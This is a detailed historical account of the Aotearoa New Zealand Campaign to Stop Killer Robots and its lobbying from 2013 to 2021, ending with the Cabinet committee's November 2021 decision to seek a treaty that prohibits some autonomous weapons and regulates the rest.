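# How New Zealand's Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lobbied for the government's 2021 policy on autonomous weapons

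## What the campaign wanted and whom it had to persuade

On 30 November 2021 Phil Twyford, New Zealand's Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control, announced that the country would push for new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A small coalition of peace, faith, human rights and technology groups, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had been asking governments for a policy of this kind since 2013. (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand.)

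### The weapons and the standard of control

An autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Ministers adopted nearly the same wording in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute of the New Zealand Cabinet committee that approved the policy. For example, a soldier might send a drone over a stretch of road to destroy armoured vehicles. If the soldier watches the video and picks out a vehicle, the drone is a remotely controlled weapon, however advanced its autopilot. If software compares the sensor readings with a stored profile and fires at whatever matches, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The soldier chose the road and the type of target, but nobody chose which vehicle to attack or when.

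The definition is broad. The Cabinet committee described a spectrum from existing systems that it considered acceptable to future ones intended to work completely outside human control. Anyone who wants a ban on autonomous weapons therefore has to say which part of the spectrum it should cover.

Campaigners judge autonomous weapons by whether they allow meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand and direct each use of force. The term has no agreed legal definition, but Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) sets out the campaign's own understanding. Operators should know what the system can and cannot do, be able to evaluate fully the setting where they will use it, and make "mindful firing decisions" instead of assuming that the technology is accurate. On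 that reading, a soldier who presses "approve" after glancing at a screen for two seconds has not exercised meaningful control, even though a human technically made the decision.

Campaigners changed how they wanted the law to apply this standard over the years. At its launch in April 2013, the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition to which the New Zealand group belongs, wanted a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. By late 2021 the demand had three parts, which the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture* on the day of Twyford's announcement: a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force; prohibitions on weapons that people cannot use with such control and on weapons that target human beings; and positive obligations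 to ensure that people control everything else. In a later statement to the Geneva talks, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade used the term "two-tier approach" for a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates the rest.

The difference between a total ban and a two-tier treaty depends on how the weapons are defined. In August 2020 Peace Movement Aotearoa, the group that coordinates the national campaign, defined killer robots as weapons that select and engage targets "without any meaningful human control". A total ban on those is roughly the upper tier of a two-tier treaty. Under the Cabinet committee's wider definition, a total ban would also cover systems that ministers thought acceptable. In its 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in RNZ's *New Zealand continues to call for ban on war robots* (2024), New Zealand rejected a "blanket ban" on autonomous weapons but asked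 for binding prohibitions and regulation. So a campaigner and a minister could both say they wanted to ban killer robots but mean quite different sets of weapons.

The campaign gave its reasons for wanting new law in its launch statement, which circulated in New Zealand as Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). Campaigners argued that machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to decide whether an attack is proportionate, as the laws of war require. They thought it unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a component manufacturer would be responsible for an unlawful killing. They also feared an arms race, and thought governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

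One reply to the argument about judgement is that better software might one day make these distinctions well. The American roboticist Ron Arkin, whom Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch described as a leading advocate of "ethical killer robots", spoke in Auckland and Christchurch in March 2015. The campaign's moral objection does not depend on how good the software gets. Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate, said at the 2013 launch that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". The New Zealand campaigners have since put more weight on the moral objection. In their 2025 submission, they ranked protecting people from attack by code and sensors above human control as the underlying ethical concern, which is why they want a separate prohibition on weapons that target people.

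### The coalition and its two demands

Peace Movement Aotearoa, founded in 1981, is a national network through which peace groups share information and resources. It set up the New Zealand campaign in April 2013, when the global campaign launched in London. The other founding supporters were the Human Rights Foundation, Pax Christi, The Peace Place and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. By August 2020 five more groups had joined: the Anglican Pacifist Fellowship, Christian World Service, the Human Rights Lawyers Association, Quaker Peace and Service, and the Artificial Intelligence Forum of New Zealand. Human Rights Watch counted 11 member organisations at the time of the policy announcement. Edwina Hughes coordinated the campaign.

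Most of these are organisations one would expect in a disarmament coalition. The AI Forum is the exception, because it brings together the country's artificial intelligence community, including people whose work a badly drafted ban might affect. Its support made it harder to present the campaign as hostile to the technology. It is less clear how much of the campaign's position the Forum endorsed. The Forum backed an international ban in *Humanitarian Disarmament*, its notice for a speaking tour in April and May 2019, but did not mention a New Zealand law.

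The speaker on that tour was Wareham, a New Zealander who worked on arms at Human Rights Watch and coordinated the global campaign from its launch. After two politics degrees at Victoria University, she worked as a researcher for the New Zealand Parliament in 1995 and 1996, then helped Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. She later led Oxfam New Zealand's work for the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bomblets) and coordinated the national coalitions on landmines and cluster munitions. Through her, the New Zealand campaign had direct contact with the people running the global one. Human Rights Watch helped found the global campaign and employed its coordinator, so its statements crediting the New Zealand group with influence come from a participant.

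In August 2020 Peace Movement Aotearoa set out two priorities for action, which it invited voters to raise with the parties before that year's election:

- a national policy leading to legislation that would prohibit the development, production or use of fully autonomous weapons in New Zealand;
- full support for the immediate start of negotiations on a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons and keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

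Campaigners wanted what diplomats call a legally binding instrument, which is a treaty, convention or protocol that legally obliges the states that join it. A political declaration sets out what governments intend but creates no legal duty.

Ministers could agree to back treaty negotiations by themselves, since that is a matter of foreign policy, although the treaty would then depend on other countries. A national law needed Parliament to pass a bill, but no foreign government could block it. The campaign argued that New Zealand should legislate at once because a treaty would take years to negotiate and adopt.

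New Zealand already had laws of this type. The New Zealand Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Disarmament and Arms Control* lists an Anti-Personnel Mines Prohibition Act of 1998 and a Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act of 2009. But each came a year after the matching treaty, and the campaign wanted a law before there was a treaty. The better precedent is the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*. The South Pacific treaty it implements let each state decide whether to allow visits by foreign ships. New Zealand went further than the treaty and barred nuclear-powered ships from its internal waters.

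### Who decides in Wellington

In its late 2020 briefing for the incoming Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade said the minister leads on policy and voting positions, including those on what officials call "new weapons of concern". The disarmament and foreign ministers have to coordinate on questions that touch wider foreign policy.

For part of the campaign, New Zealand had no disarmament minister to lobby. Wareham wrote in Human Rights Watch's *New Zealand sits out killer robots debate* (2015) that the government had abolished the portfolio in 2011 without explanation. The campaign's early correspondence went to the foreign minister, Murray McCully. By 2019 there was a disarmament minister again, but the same person was also foreign minister until the 2020 election. Twyford's appointment gave the campaign a disarmament minister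 who was not also foreign minister.

The Ministry is the lead agency and writes the advice. In late 2020 only four people in its International Security and Disarmament Division worked full time on disarmament and non-proliferation policy, which covered everything from nuclear weapons to the arms trade. The campaign therefore had few officials to persuade there, but they had to divide their time between autonomous weapons and all other weapons.

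The New Zealand Defence Force does not set disarmament policy, but ministers consult it, and it had a clear interest in this one. The Cabinet committee noted that some autonomous weapons offer potential military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. Twyford promised in his announcement, which Inside Government reprinted, that the policy would preserve "interoperability with key defence partners", meaning that New Zealand's forces could operate alongside theirs. The Washington Post (2021) recalled that the United States had earlier suspended New Zealand from a military alliance over its ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered American warships, and that the two countries took decades to repair their defence relations fully.

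A change this large in national position goes to Cabinet. Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee considered the paper on autonomous weapons on 16 November 2021. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern chaired the meeting, and Twyford was among the eight ministers present. The campaign therefore had to persuade one minister, who then had to bring a proposal that colleagues with other priorities would accept.

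Members of Parliament outside the government have less power over the policy. A select committee is a group of MPs that hears evidence and reports on bills, petitions and inquiries. It can question officials, put their answers on the public record and recommend a course of action, but it cannot make foreign policy or oblige ministers to follow its advice. The campaign ran into that limit after a hearing on autonomous weapons in May 2019. Members of the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee repeatedly urged the government at the hearing to take a principled position, but fifteen months later Peace Movement Aotearoa reported no progress.

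### A seat on the advisory committee

The 1987 Act also created the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control, a channel to government that few campaigns have. The disarmament minister chairs it by law, and the foreign minister appoints the other eight members for terms of up to three years. The committee advises the foreign minister on any disarmament matters it thinks fit and the Prime Minister on how the Act is working. It also recommends grants for public education on disarmament and can publish reports.

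Hughes was one of the eight members in 2020 and 2021, and her term ran to 31 December 2021. Wareham had been a member from 2006 to 2012. Both women also served in the three years before January 2025. That month the foreign minister, Winston Peters, thanked them as outgoing members in *New Public Advisory Committee On Disarmament And Arms Control*.

In 2020, officials advised the incoming minister, Twyford, to engage early with people outside government. They proposed a meeting of the committee in Wellington in early December, having checked that all the other members could attend. Hughes, the campaign's coordinator, therefore had a statutory seat on the committee of the minister she was lobbying, in the year when he developed the policy. The seat gave her the same access to Twyford as the other seven appointed members, but it does not show what anyone said at meetings, whether the committee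 spent much time on autonomous weapons, or whether her advice changed his mind.

### The consensus rule in Geneva, and what campaigners expected

The obvious forum for the negotiations that the campaign wanted New Zealand to support was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or prohibits particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 through a group of governmental experts. Agreement there is difficult because they take decisions by consensus, so one state can stop what all the others want. The rule still had this effect at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report and the conference ended without starting treaty negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules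 on AI weapons*).

New Zealand officials told the incoming minister in 2020 that the CCW had failed to make progress on important issues for two decades, and that states had negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside it. A government that supported a treaty could therefore argue for it in Geneva, where a veto was likely, or be ready to help start talks outside the CCW. Campaigners wanted governments to do both. Shortly before the CCW meetings of December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) called on states to seek a negotiating mandate there and, if that failed, to commit to negotiations elsewhere.

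Campaigners expected much of New Zealand largely because it had helped negotiate earlier weapons bans outside forums that require consensus. It belonged to the core groups of states behind the landmine and cluster munition bans, and it hosted one of the cluster munition negotiating conferences in Wellington in 2008. In 2017 it was among the countries that convened negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it ratified that treaty the next year although the United States and Australia opposed it. The nuclear ban is an imperfect comparison because New Zealand had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas its armed forces might one day want some of the autonomous systems that their partners were developing.

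Still, campaigners judged the government by that record, and in the early years it did badly. At the Geneva meeting of April 2015, New Zealand's representative was in "listening mode" and offered no view on a ban. Wareham wrote afterwards that, except perhaps for Belgium, "no other country with similar disarmament credentials was as quiet."

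## How the campaign pressed ministers, officials and MPs, 2013 to 2021

### McCully's promise

On 23 May 2013, a month after its launch, the campaign wrote to the foreign minister, Murray McCully. The UN Human Rights Council was about to discuss a report on lethal autonomous robots by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. According to Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013), the campaigners asked the government to consider its policy on fully autonomous weapons and explain it publicly, with particular attention to the ethical, legal and technical concerns in Heyns's report. They also asked it to endorse his four recommendations. This was a smaller request than the ban the global campaign wanted.

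The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in* reproduces parts of McCully's reply of 12 July 2013. He wrote that the government had no "firm policy" yet and agreed that the issue "merits further consideration". He promised that New Zealand would keep taking part in international discussions and would "develop national policy in this area". In these passages he didn't say when the policy would come or what it might contain, so almost any policy would have kept the promise. But the campaigners now had a minister's written admission that New Zealand had no firm policy, and they were still citing it in 2020.

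Peace Movement Aotearoa organised public talks by Wareham in Wellington and Auckland in December 2013. At first the campaign had some reason to be patient with the government. In May 2014, at the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons, New Zealand's representative named human control as a key area for future work, on both legal and ethical grounds, and recommended further discussion there and in other bodies such as the Human Rights Council.

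Wareham thought New Zealand had failed to deliver on McCully's commitment by staying in "listening mode" at the second meeting, in April 2015. Writing for Human Rights Watch, she listed issues the delegation had not addressed, including whether the laws of war would permit the weapons and whether police or border forces might use them. She asked whether New Zealand's diplomats had too much other work, or whether Ron Arkin's visit the month before had made a difference, but she had no evidence for either explanation.

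Wareham repeated the complaint to RNZ, the national broadcaster. In RNZ's *Activist disappointed by stance on killer robots* (2015), a spokesperson for McCully said New Zealand would develop a policy with other governments once the international community was clearer about the weapons. In 2013 McCully had promised a national policy without making it depend on anyone else.

In August 2015 Peace Movement Aotearoa held a forum in Wellington on several topics, including autonomous weapons. The speakers included Marnie Lloydd of the New Zealand Red Cross and Thomas Nash, a New Zealander whose British organisation, Article 36, had helped found the global campaign. The Otago Daily Times ran a long feature on autonomous weapons the same week. Edwina Hughes told its writer that the government had consistently failed to produce the policy her group had been requesting since 2013. As Munro reported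 in *Machine Gunners*, McCully's office replied with its fullest explanation so far. It said that the technology did not exist yet, and that New Zealand would take a position with other governments once they better understood the weapons' likely impact and how to distinguish between "automated and autonomous weapons".

The line between automated and autonomous weapons was hard to draw. A missile defence system that fires by itself at incoming rockets is automated on one definition and autonomous on another, and officials were still struggling with definitions four years later. The point about timing is a weaker reply to this campaign, which wanted a pre-emptive ban. Campaigners thought states would find the weapons easier to ban before armed forces had bought them, so they saw the fact that nobody had built the technology as a reason to hurry. And if every government waits for the others'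 positions to become clearer, none of them has to act. Robert Patman, a professor of politics at Otago, told Munro that governments might not reach an agreement if left to themselves, though he thought public pressure might eventually force one.

The global campaign drew on Munro's feature but may have overstated what the experts in it said. It listed six New Zealand experts from the article as supporters of a pre-emptive ban. Munro quotes all six as worried about the weapons or opposed to them, but none as asking for a ban. Mark Sagar, an artificial intelligence researcher at Auckland University, for example, called killer robots "a stupid and dangerous idea".

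### Winston Peters and the argument about existing law

The campaign had new ministers to lobby after the 2017 election, when Jacinda Ardern became Prime Minister and Winston Peters foreign minister. In February 2018 Ardern restored the disarmament portfolio and gave it to Peters. Two months later, in *The truly killer app literally kills*, Nash (2018) urged them both to direct New Zealand's negotiators to join the countries calling for a ban. He said other governments were surprisingly keen to have New Zealand on their side, in answer to doubts that anyone would listen to a small country, and that he had seen diplomats bump fists after securing its vote at the UN.

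On 27 August 2018, as another round of talks opened in Geneva, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made a longer public case. It asked the government to support treaty negotiations starting in 2019, as Austria and others had proposed, and to develop a national policy leading to a law against the weapons. It cited McCully's letter from five years earlier and quoted Ardern, who had said she restored the portfolio to "ensure New Zealand's voice is heard" on disarmament. It could also point to Belgium, the other country that had stayed quiet in 2015. In July 2018 the Belgian parliament had called on its government to support international efforts for a ban and ensure the Belgian army never used such weapons.

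The campaign also had new support from the technology sector. In a May 2018 report, the AI Forum recommended that New Zealand review its position and consider a more prominent role in the movement for a treaty. This was milder than what the campaign wanted, because a review could leave the position unchanged. In July the Forum went further and signed an international pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Aeronavics, a New Zealand company, also signed.

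The campaigners tried again on 14 September, two days after the European Parliament voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a resolution seeking an international ban. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Killer robot ban* (2018) called on the government to follow the Parliament's lead and repeated the demand for a national law.

By early 2019 New Zealand had taken a position in Geneva that campaigners did not like. Its delegation had argued that a human "on the loop" could ensure meaningful human control. A person in that role watches the weapon and can stop it, but the weapon does not wait for approval before it attacks. The delegation wanted to combine this oversight with software limits on what the weapon could select and engage.

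Artificial intelligence researchers made that argument in an open letter to Peters in March 2019, copied to Juliet Gerrard, the Prime Minister's chief science adviser. A signatory posted the text as *LAWS = Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). The researchers wrote that fighting often moves too fast for an "abort" button to give a person meaningful control, and that people are bad at supervising autonomous systems over long periods. Programming limits on targets, they wrote, would not change this. They asked New Zealand to announce support for a ban at the UN meeting later that month and to work for a treaty.

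This was the most useful thing anyone on the campaign's side had yet sent the minister. Most earlier appeals rested on morality or on New Zealand's reputation, and a minister could agree with both without acting. The researchers disputed a factual claim about how people supervise machines, a subject on which they had some expertise and the government's diplomats presumably had less.

Three of them, Michael Winikoff, Stephen Cranefield and Alistair Knott, made the case to the public that July in Victoria University of Wellington's *Time to take LAWS into our own hands* (2019). They counted nearly 60 fellow signatories. They wrote that an abort button is easy to disable, and that the person in charge of it could be coerced or replaced with a system that does nothing. They also rejected the argument that robots might spare civilians by making fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers, because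 in their view it wrongly assumes that wars would otherwise stay the same. Swarms of small armed drones, they argued, would be cheap enough for violent groups to buy and could pick out people by skin colour or Facebook group membership.

A treaty between states would not directly stop such groups, especially if, as the three also wrote, the necessary techniques are already well developed. The three relied on the example of chemical weapons. They argued that no company will make and sell these weapons and that any country that uses them faces immediate condemnation, so their use is rare, though it has not ended. They also conceded that the ban should not cover existing defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles, which addressed McCully's old worry about definitions.

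New Zealand did not make the announcement the researchers wanted. Wareham wrote for Human Rights Watch that, at the March meeting, New Zealand said states could develop and use lethal autonomous weapons as long as the weapons passed a legal review and their users obeyed the law. In a legal review, a government checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon before adopting it. New Zealand also had not commented on a formal proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a treaty on human control.

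Peters replied to the campaign on 16 April 2019. In the lines Peace Movement Aotearoa later quoted, he wrote that "international law already sets limits" on the weapons, and that New Zealand would concentrate on using that law to ensure there would "always be meaningful human control" over weapons with autonomous functions.

Peters no longer said, as McCully had, that it was too early to have a view, and he had adopted the campaigners' own phrase, "meaningful human control". But nobody has agreed what the phrase means, so he could accept the standard without accepting what campaigners meant by it. New Zealand's delegation thought a supervisor with a stop button could provide such control, and the researchers had just explained why they disagreed. The campaign now had to show that existing law was inadequate, which was harder than complaining about the government's silence.

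### The hearing of May 2019

The campaign had scheduled Wareham to brief voluntary organisations in Christchurch on the day Peters signed his reply. The rest of her tour included Dunedin, where two computing departments at the University of Otago co-hosted, then Wellington and Auckland. She gave the Wellington lecture on the evening of 1 May and appeared before Parliament's Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee the next morning.

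In an article before the hearing, she had compared the government's delay with its record on guns. New Zealand had just banned semi-automatic firearms after the murders at two Christchurch mosques in March. In 1997 an official review had recommended changes to the firearms law, but successive governments had failed to make them. She admitted that the weapons were completely different, but argued that governments tend to act on warnings only after people have died.

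At the hearing she asked for a change of vote and, according to RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019), for New Zealand to lead negotiations on a global treaty that clearly prohibited the weapons. She told the MPs that artificial intelligence had great benefits, but that using it as a tool for killing crossed a dangerous line. Newshub reported that she called the country's position "meek and timid, weak and insufficient".

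Ministry officials told the committee that international law already banned these weapons implicitly and that they were pushing to make the ban explicit. They said getting countries to agree on definitions was hard. Newshub reported that the Ministry did not want to push too hard for a ban yet, because it hoped to bring as many countries along as possible.

This is hard to reconcile with what Wareham had heard from Geneva a few weeks earlier. If the law already bans autonomous weapons, a state cannot develop them and then clear them through a legal review. Officials may have meant only that the law forbids weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But that is true of any weapon, and it leaves open which autonomous weapons are illegal, the question campaigners wanted a treaty to settle. Both accounts are second-hand, one from a campaigner and one from a journalist's summary, so the officials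 may have been more careful than they sound.

The Ministry and Wareham also disagreed about tactics. The Ministry wanted broad support first, which makes sense under the consensus rule at the Geneva talks. Wareham, who had worked on the landmine treaty, thought New Zealand could begin with the countries that were ready.

Wareham told the MPs that New Zealand was the only country with a dedicated disarmament minister, and that Peters should lead an international effort. When a reporter put this to him, Peters asked why the reporter was "being used as a conduit", since nobody had yet made the request to him. He offered to supply a paper on the subject but would not treat such a serious issue "flippantly" by commenting off the cuff.

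Ron Mark, the defence minister and a member of Peters's party, was more forthcoming. He was personally uncomfortable with machines making life-or-death decisions and thought the government felt the same way. He also wondered what counts as an autonomous killing device, because he understood that some were already on sale in New Zealand for killing pests. It was a fair question, since a trap that identifies and kills a stoat selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. Anyone drafting a national law would have to make it cover weapons but not pest control.

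David Seymour, the leader of the ACT party, joked that if Ardern went to see Vladimir Putin, "those killer robots would be quaking in their boots". He also said Peters was the wrong man to lead a campaign because he would not know how to switch a robot on or off. Campaigners had to take the underlying objection seriously, because New Zealand cannot make Russia give up a weapon it wants. Nash had given one answer the year before, when he wrote that even if success was unlikely, it was worth trying in case it proved possible.

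The campaign's account was much more positive and described committee members repeatedly urging a principled position. RNZ and Newshub did not report those exchanges, so the description relies on campaigners, who wanted that support. Officials had also now explained the government's legal position in front of MPs and journalists, which was useful to campaigners because they could hold officials to it.

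### From the 2020 election to the petition

The campaigners appealed to voters in August 2020. Human Rights Watch had just published a review of the positions of 97 countries, 30 of which wanted a ban, and Peace Movement Aotearoa used it to show how far New Zealand had fallen behind. It again cited the 2013 promise. It also noted that New Zealand's diplomats had told other countries that governments should work with civil society on such new technologies, and complained that this had not happened "to any discernible degree". It suggested that voters question the parties about its two priorities.

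This was part of "Let's Get Disarmament on the Agenda", the group's wider effort to make disarmament an issue before the October election. Peace Movement Aotearoa's *NGO information for the biennial report of the UN Secretary-General* (2022) describes the educational material the group produced but does not include the parties' answers, so it is impossible to say whether the questions affected what the parties promised.

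The election did give the campaign a new minister, Phil Twyford. On 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched a petition to Parliament called "Act Now on Killer Robots". It contained two requests to the House of Representatives, both "as a matter of urgency":

- to pass a law prohibiting the development, production and use of lethal autonomous weapon systems in New Zealand;
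- to urge the government to support negotiations on a treaty that would keep meaningful human control over the use of force by prohibiting such weapons.

In 2018 and 2020 campaigners had asked for a national policy "leading to legislation". Now they asked MPs to pass the law itself, though on the treaty they could only ask them to urge ministers to act. The wording was also simpler than the three-part demand the campaign would make on the day Twyford announced his policy. It did not define the weapons or ask for rules on systems that would remain legal.

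The campaigners collected support for their petition for more than nine months. They had planned to hand it to Twyford at an event, but because of Covid-19 restrictions they moved the event online, to 1pm on Wednesday 29 September 2021, according to their notice in Scoop's *New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. The campaign later wrote that it presented the petition to Parliament on 30 September. The minister probably received it on the Wednesday and the House on the Thursday.

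Murray Overton, the national director of Christian World Service, was among those who spoke over Zoom. "There are already too many ways to kill and maim people," he told Twyford, in the speech that Christian World Service (2021) published. He said that the world had spent nearly two trillion US dollars on its armed forces the year before, that his organisation worked with partners in places such as Palestine and South Sudan, and that the World Council of Churches supported a pre-emptive ban. Members of yDISARM, a youth project, also spoke. They had issued a Youth Call for Action in support of the petition.

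Much of this support came from inside the coalition. Christian World Service was a member of the campaign, and yDISARM is a project of Peace Movement Aotearoa. Some later support came from people less closely tied to the coalition. MPs considering the petition received the AI researchers' open letter and a supporting submission from the appointed members of the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control. The committee was not entirely separate from the campaign, since Hughes had been one of those members since 2019.

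The number of people who signed the petition is unknown. The campaign, Christian World Service and Human Rights Watch all describe the petition without giving a figure, and campaigners usually mention a large one. Treating the petition as a measure of public opinion would be unwise.

The petition cannot have started the government's work on a policy either, because by the time of the handover Twyford had already given speeches, hosted a dialogue with experts and seen the results of a public opinion survey. At most it could have influenced how he finished the work, and he took his proposal to a Cabinet committee seven weeks later. The Conversation's *New Zealand could take a global lead* observed that August that New Zealand had still not joined the 30 states formally calling for a ban. Eight years of letters and meetings had brought the campaign a minister's promise, a parliamentary hearing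 and a public record of the government's reasons, but the policy McCully had promised still did not exist when Twyford accepted the petition.

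## How the government made its policy and what Cabinet agreed

### Twyford's year of consultation

Phil Twyford had been a campaigner himself. He was the founding executive director of Oxfam New Zealand and later ran Oxfam's global advocacy from Washington, according to his biography in *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021), Tech New Zealand's notice for a consultation that June. He had also held Labour's disarmament portfolio in opposition. As a minister he also worked on trade, the environment and immigration, but unlike Winston Peters before him, he did not have to run foreign policy as a whole.

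The organisers of the June consultation wrote that Twyford had "accelerated the pace of policy development". He talked to New Zealand's main multilateral allies, gave speeches at universities around the country and, in April, addressed a symposium of national and international experts (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

Twyford spoke at the University of Otago in May. In *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*, Currie (2021) reported for the student magazine Critic that Twyford said the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but would have to compromise in practice, although there was "a line which shouldn't be crossed". When Currie asked about disarmament within New Zealand, Twyford replied that his role was "purely international". The question was about the country's own armed forces, not a law against killer robots, but the answer was still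 discouraging for campaigners who wanted such a law.

On 21 June Twyford and Ministry officials met technology companies in Auckland, at an event for the AI Forum's members and other interested people. Katy Donnelly, who led the Ministry's work on autonomous weapons and had been a disarmament diplomat in Geneva from 2015 to 2018, spoke at the event. The organisers invited companies to say whether regulation might affect what they were developing, how much human control was ethically necessary, and how to stop others from using New Zealand technology to do harm. They also asked which weapons the policy should cover, so the scope was apparently still open five months before Cabinet decided. In their notice, they warned that regulation could unintentionally harm innovation or industry.

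In August Twyford hosted a "Dialogue on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Human Control" at Parliament, where the speakers came from civil society groups, among them Human Rights Watch and the New Zealand Red Cross. Later that month the Delta variant of Covid-19 meant that the remaining events, including a consultation with young people, had to move online. Twyford also led a university discussion. Victoria University of Wellington's *Working together for disarmament* advertised it on the grounds that young New Zealanders' views on the subject were "not well known".

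The Defence Force and other agencies also took part, but mostly out of public view. Twyford's meetings with people outside government are therefore much easier to trace than the advice he received from defence officials, though that advice may well have had more effect on the wording.

### What the public thought

The Ministry commissioned a survey to inform the policy, and the polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 people. Seventy-two percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons, including 81 percent of women and 62 percent of men. Human Rights Watch reported that opponents outnumbered supporters in every gender, age, ethnic, regional, income and education group.

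In its *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) said the survey had asked about using the weapons in war, and that one of people's main concerns was that the weapons would cross a moral line. In a separate consultation with civil society, academics, technical experts and businesses, MFAT also found that ethical concerns drove opposition.

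A random sample of 2,000 would give the 72 percent figure a margin of error of about two percentage points. The wording of the question matters more, and neither Human Rights Watch nor the Ministry's submission quotes it. Most people have never had to think about these weapons, so their answers might depend on whether the question described a machine that "decides to kill" or one that shoots down missiles. The survey is good evidence that New Zealanders disliked the idea of autonomous weapons in war, but weaker evidence on whether they wanted a treaty or which weapons they would have banned.

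Public opinion in other countries was similar. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a poll for the global campaign, found that an average of 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed the weapons, while 21 percent supported them. Ipsos had found almost the same results in late 2018. Even so, many governments had opposed or avoided treaty talks.

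### Allies and industry

Twyford cited the survey at the August dialogue. Writing in The Conversation that month, the researchers Moses, Ford and Troath said Twyford's statements wavered "between bullish and reserved", and found little evidence that public opinion would shift a government they considered conservative and watchful.

The first was New Zealand's defence relationships. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in military robotics and artificial intelligence, and wanted systems that would help allied forces coordinate on the battlefield. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate those systems, its forces might be shut out of exercises where allies were trying them out. The three thought the foreign affairs and defence ministries were unlikely to risk this when the country was already under pressure to take a stronger line on China.

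The other obstacle was economic, because a broad rule against helping to build autonomous weapons might also cover a good deal of ordinary research. New Zealand companies and universities work on computer vision, robotics and swarm intelligence, which all have civilian uses but could end up in somebody else's weapons. People were already arguing publicly about Rocket Lab, an American-owned company that launches satellites from New Zealand, because some of its payloads belonged to the US military.

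Moses, Ford and Troath suggested finding out what local researchers were developing and what the country's defence partners were likely to deploy. They also mentioned the national law the campaign was petitioning for. They thought it might show that the government lacked commitment to principle, but that it would face resistance from the same military and commercial interests.

The policy that ministers approved three months later accommodated both defence and industry. It did not include a total ban, and nothing in it stopped New Zealand's forces from training beside allies that use autonomous weapons. RNZ's *Where does NZ stand on killer drones?* (2025) said its caveats "carved out room" for the Defence Force to keep working with American and Australian technology. When Twyford announced the policy, he promised that companies could still pursue the peaceful development of artificial intelligence,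 and the policy created no new duties for them at home. Edwina Hughes said the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was impressed by the effort put into getting the technology industry and the whole of government to agree.

Moses, Ford and Troath were wrong about how far the government would move, but they correctly identified what it would protect. Twyford found a position acceptable both to the public and to military and commercial interests, so public opinion did not have to override those interests.

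### What ministers agreed on 16 November

Cabinet's External Relations and Security Committee "noted" four points and then "agreed" to a nine-part policy. The points included the definition of the weapons, the spectrum of autonomy, the interest of New Zealand's military partners, and the "serious legal, ethical and security risks" of leaving future systems unregulated. Ministers accepted that the risks generally grow as weapons become more autonomous. The full Cabinet has a separate minute on the same proposal.

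The first thing the New Zealand Cabinet committee agreed was that there is "an urgent need to agree new and adequate rules and limits". This was the largest change from earlier policy, as Peters had relied on the limits in existing law in 2019. The committee also said new rules would help countries realise the weapons' "potential military benefits", a reason campaigners were unlikely to give. It presumably meant that armed forces can adopt a technology with more confidence once they know what they may lawfully do with it.

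Ministers then agreed that New Zealand would advocate a legally binding instrument. In the meantime it would support weaker measures, such as guidelines, declarations and norms, as long as these did not hinder binding rules later. Diplomats could pursue these measures while a treaty was out of reach, but they could also report progress without getting closer to one.

In the treaty, New Zealand would seek "an express prohibition" on autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". For all other autonomous weapons, it would seek controls or positive obligations to ensure "sufficient human control or oversight" throughout the weapon's life. These controls could apply long before anyone fires the weapon. For example, designers might have to limit the types of target, and commanders might have to restrict where and when the weapon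 can operate.

The decision omits the phrase "meaningful human control", which Peters had used in his 2019 letter. Ministers asked for "sufficient" control and allowed "oversight" as an alternative. Replacing "meaningful" with "sufficient" may not matter much, because neither word has an agreed definition. Allowing oversight could matter more, because it left open whether a supervisor with a stop button is enough. The artificial intelligence researchers had challenged Peters on this point.

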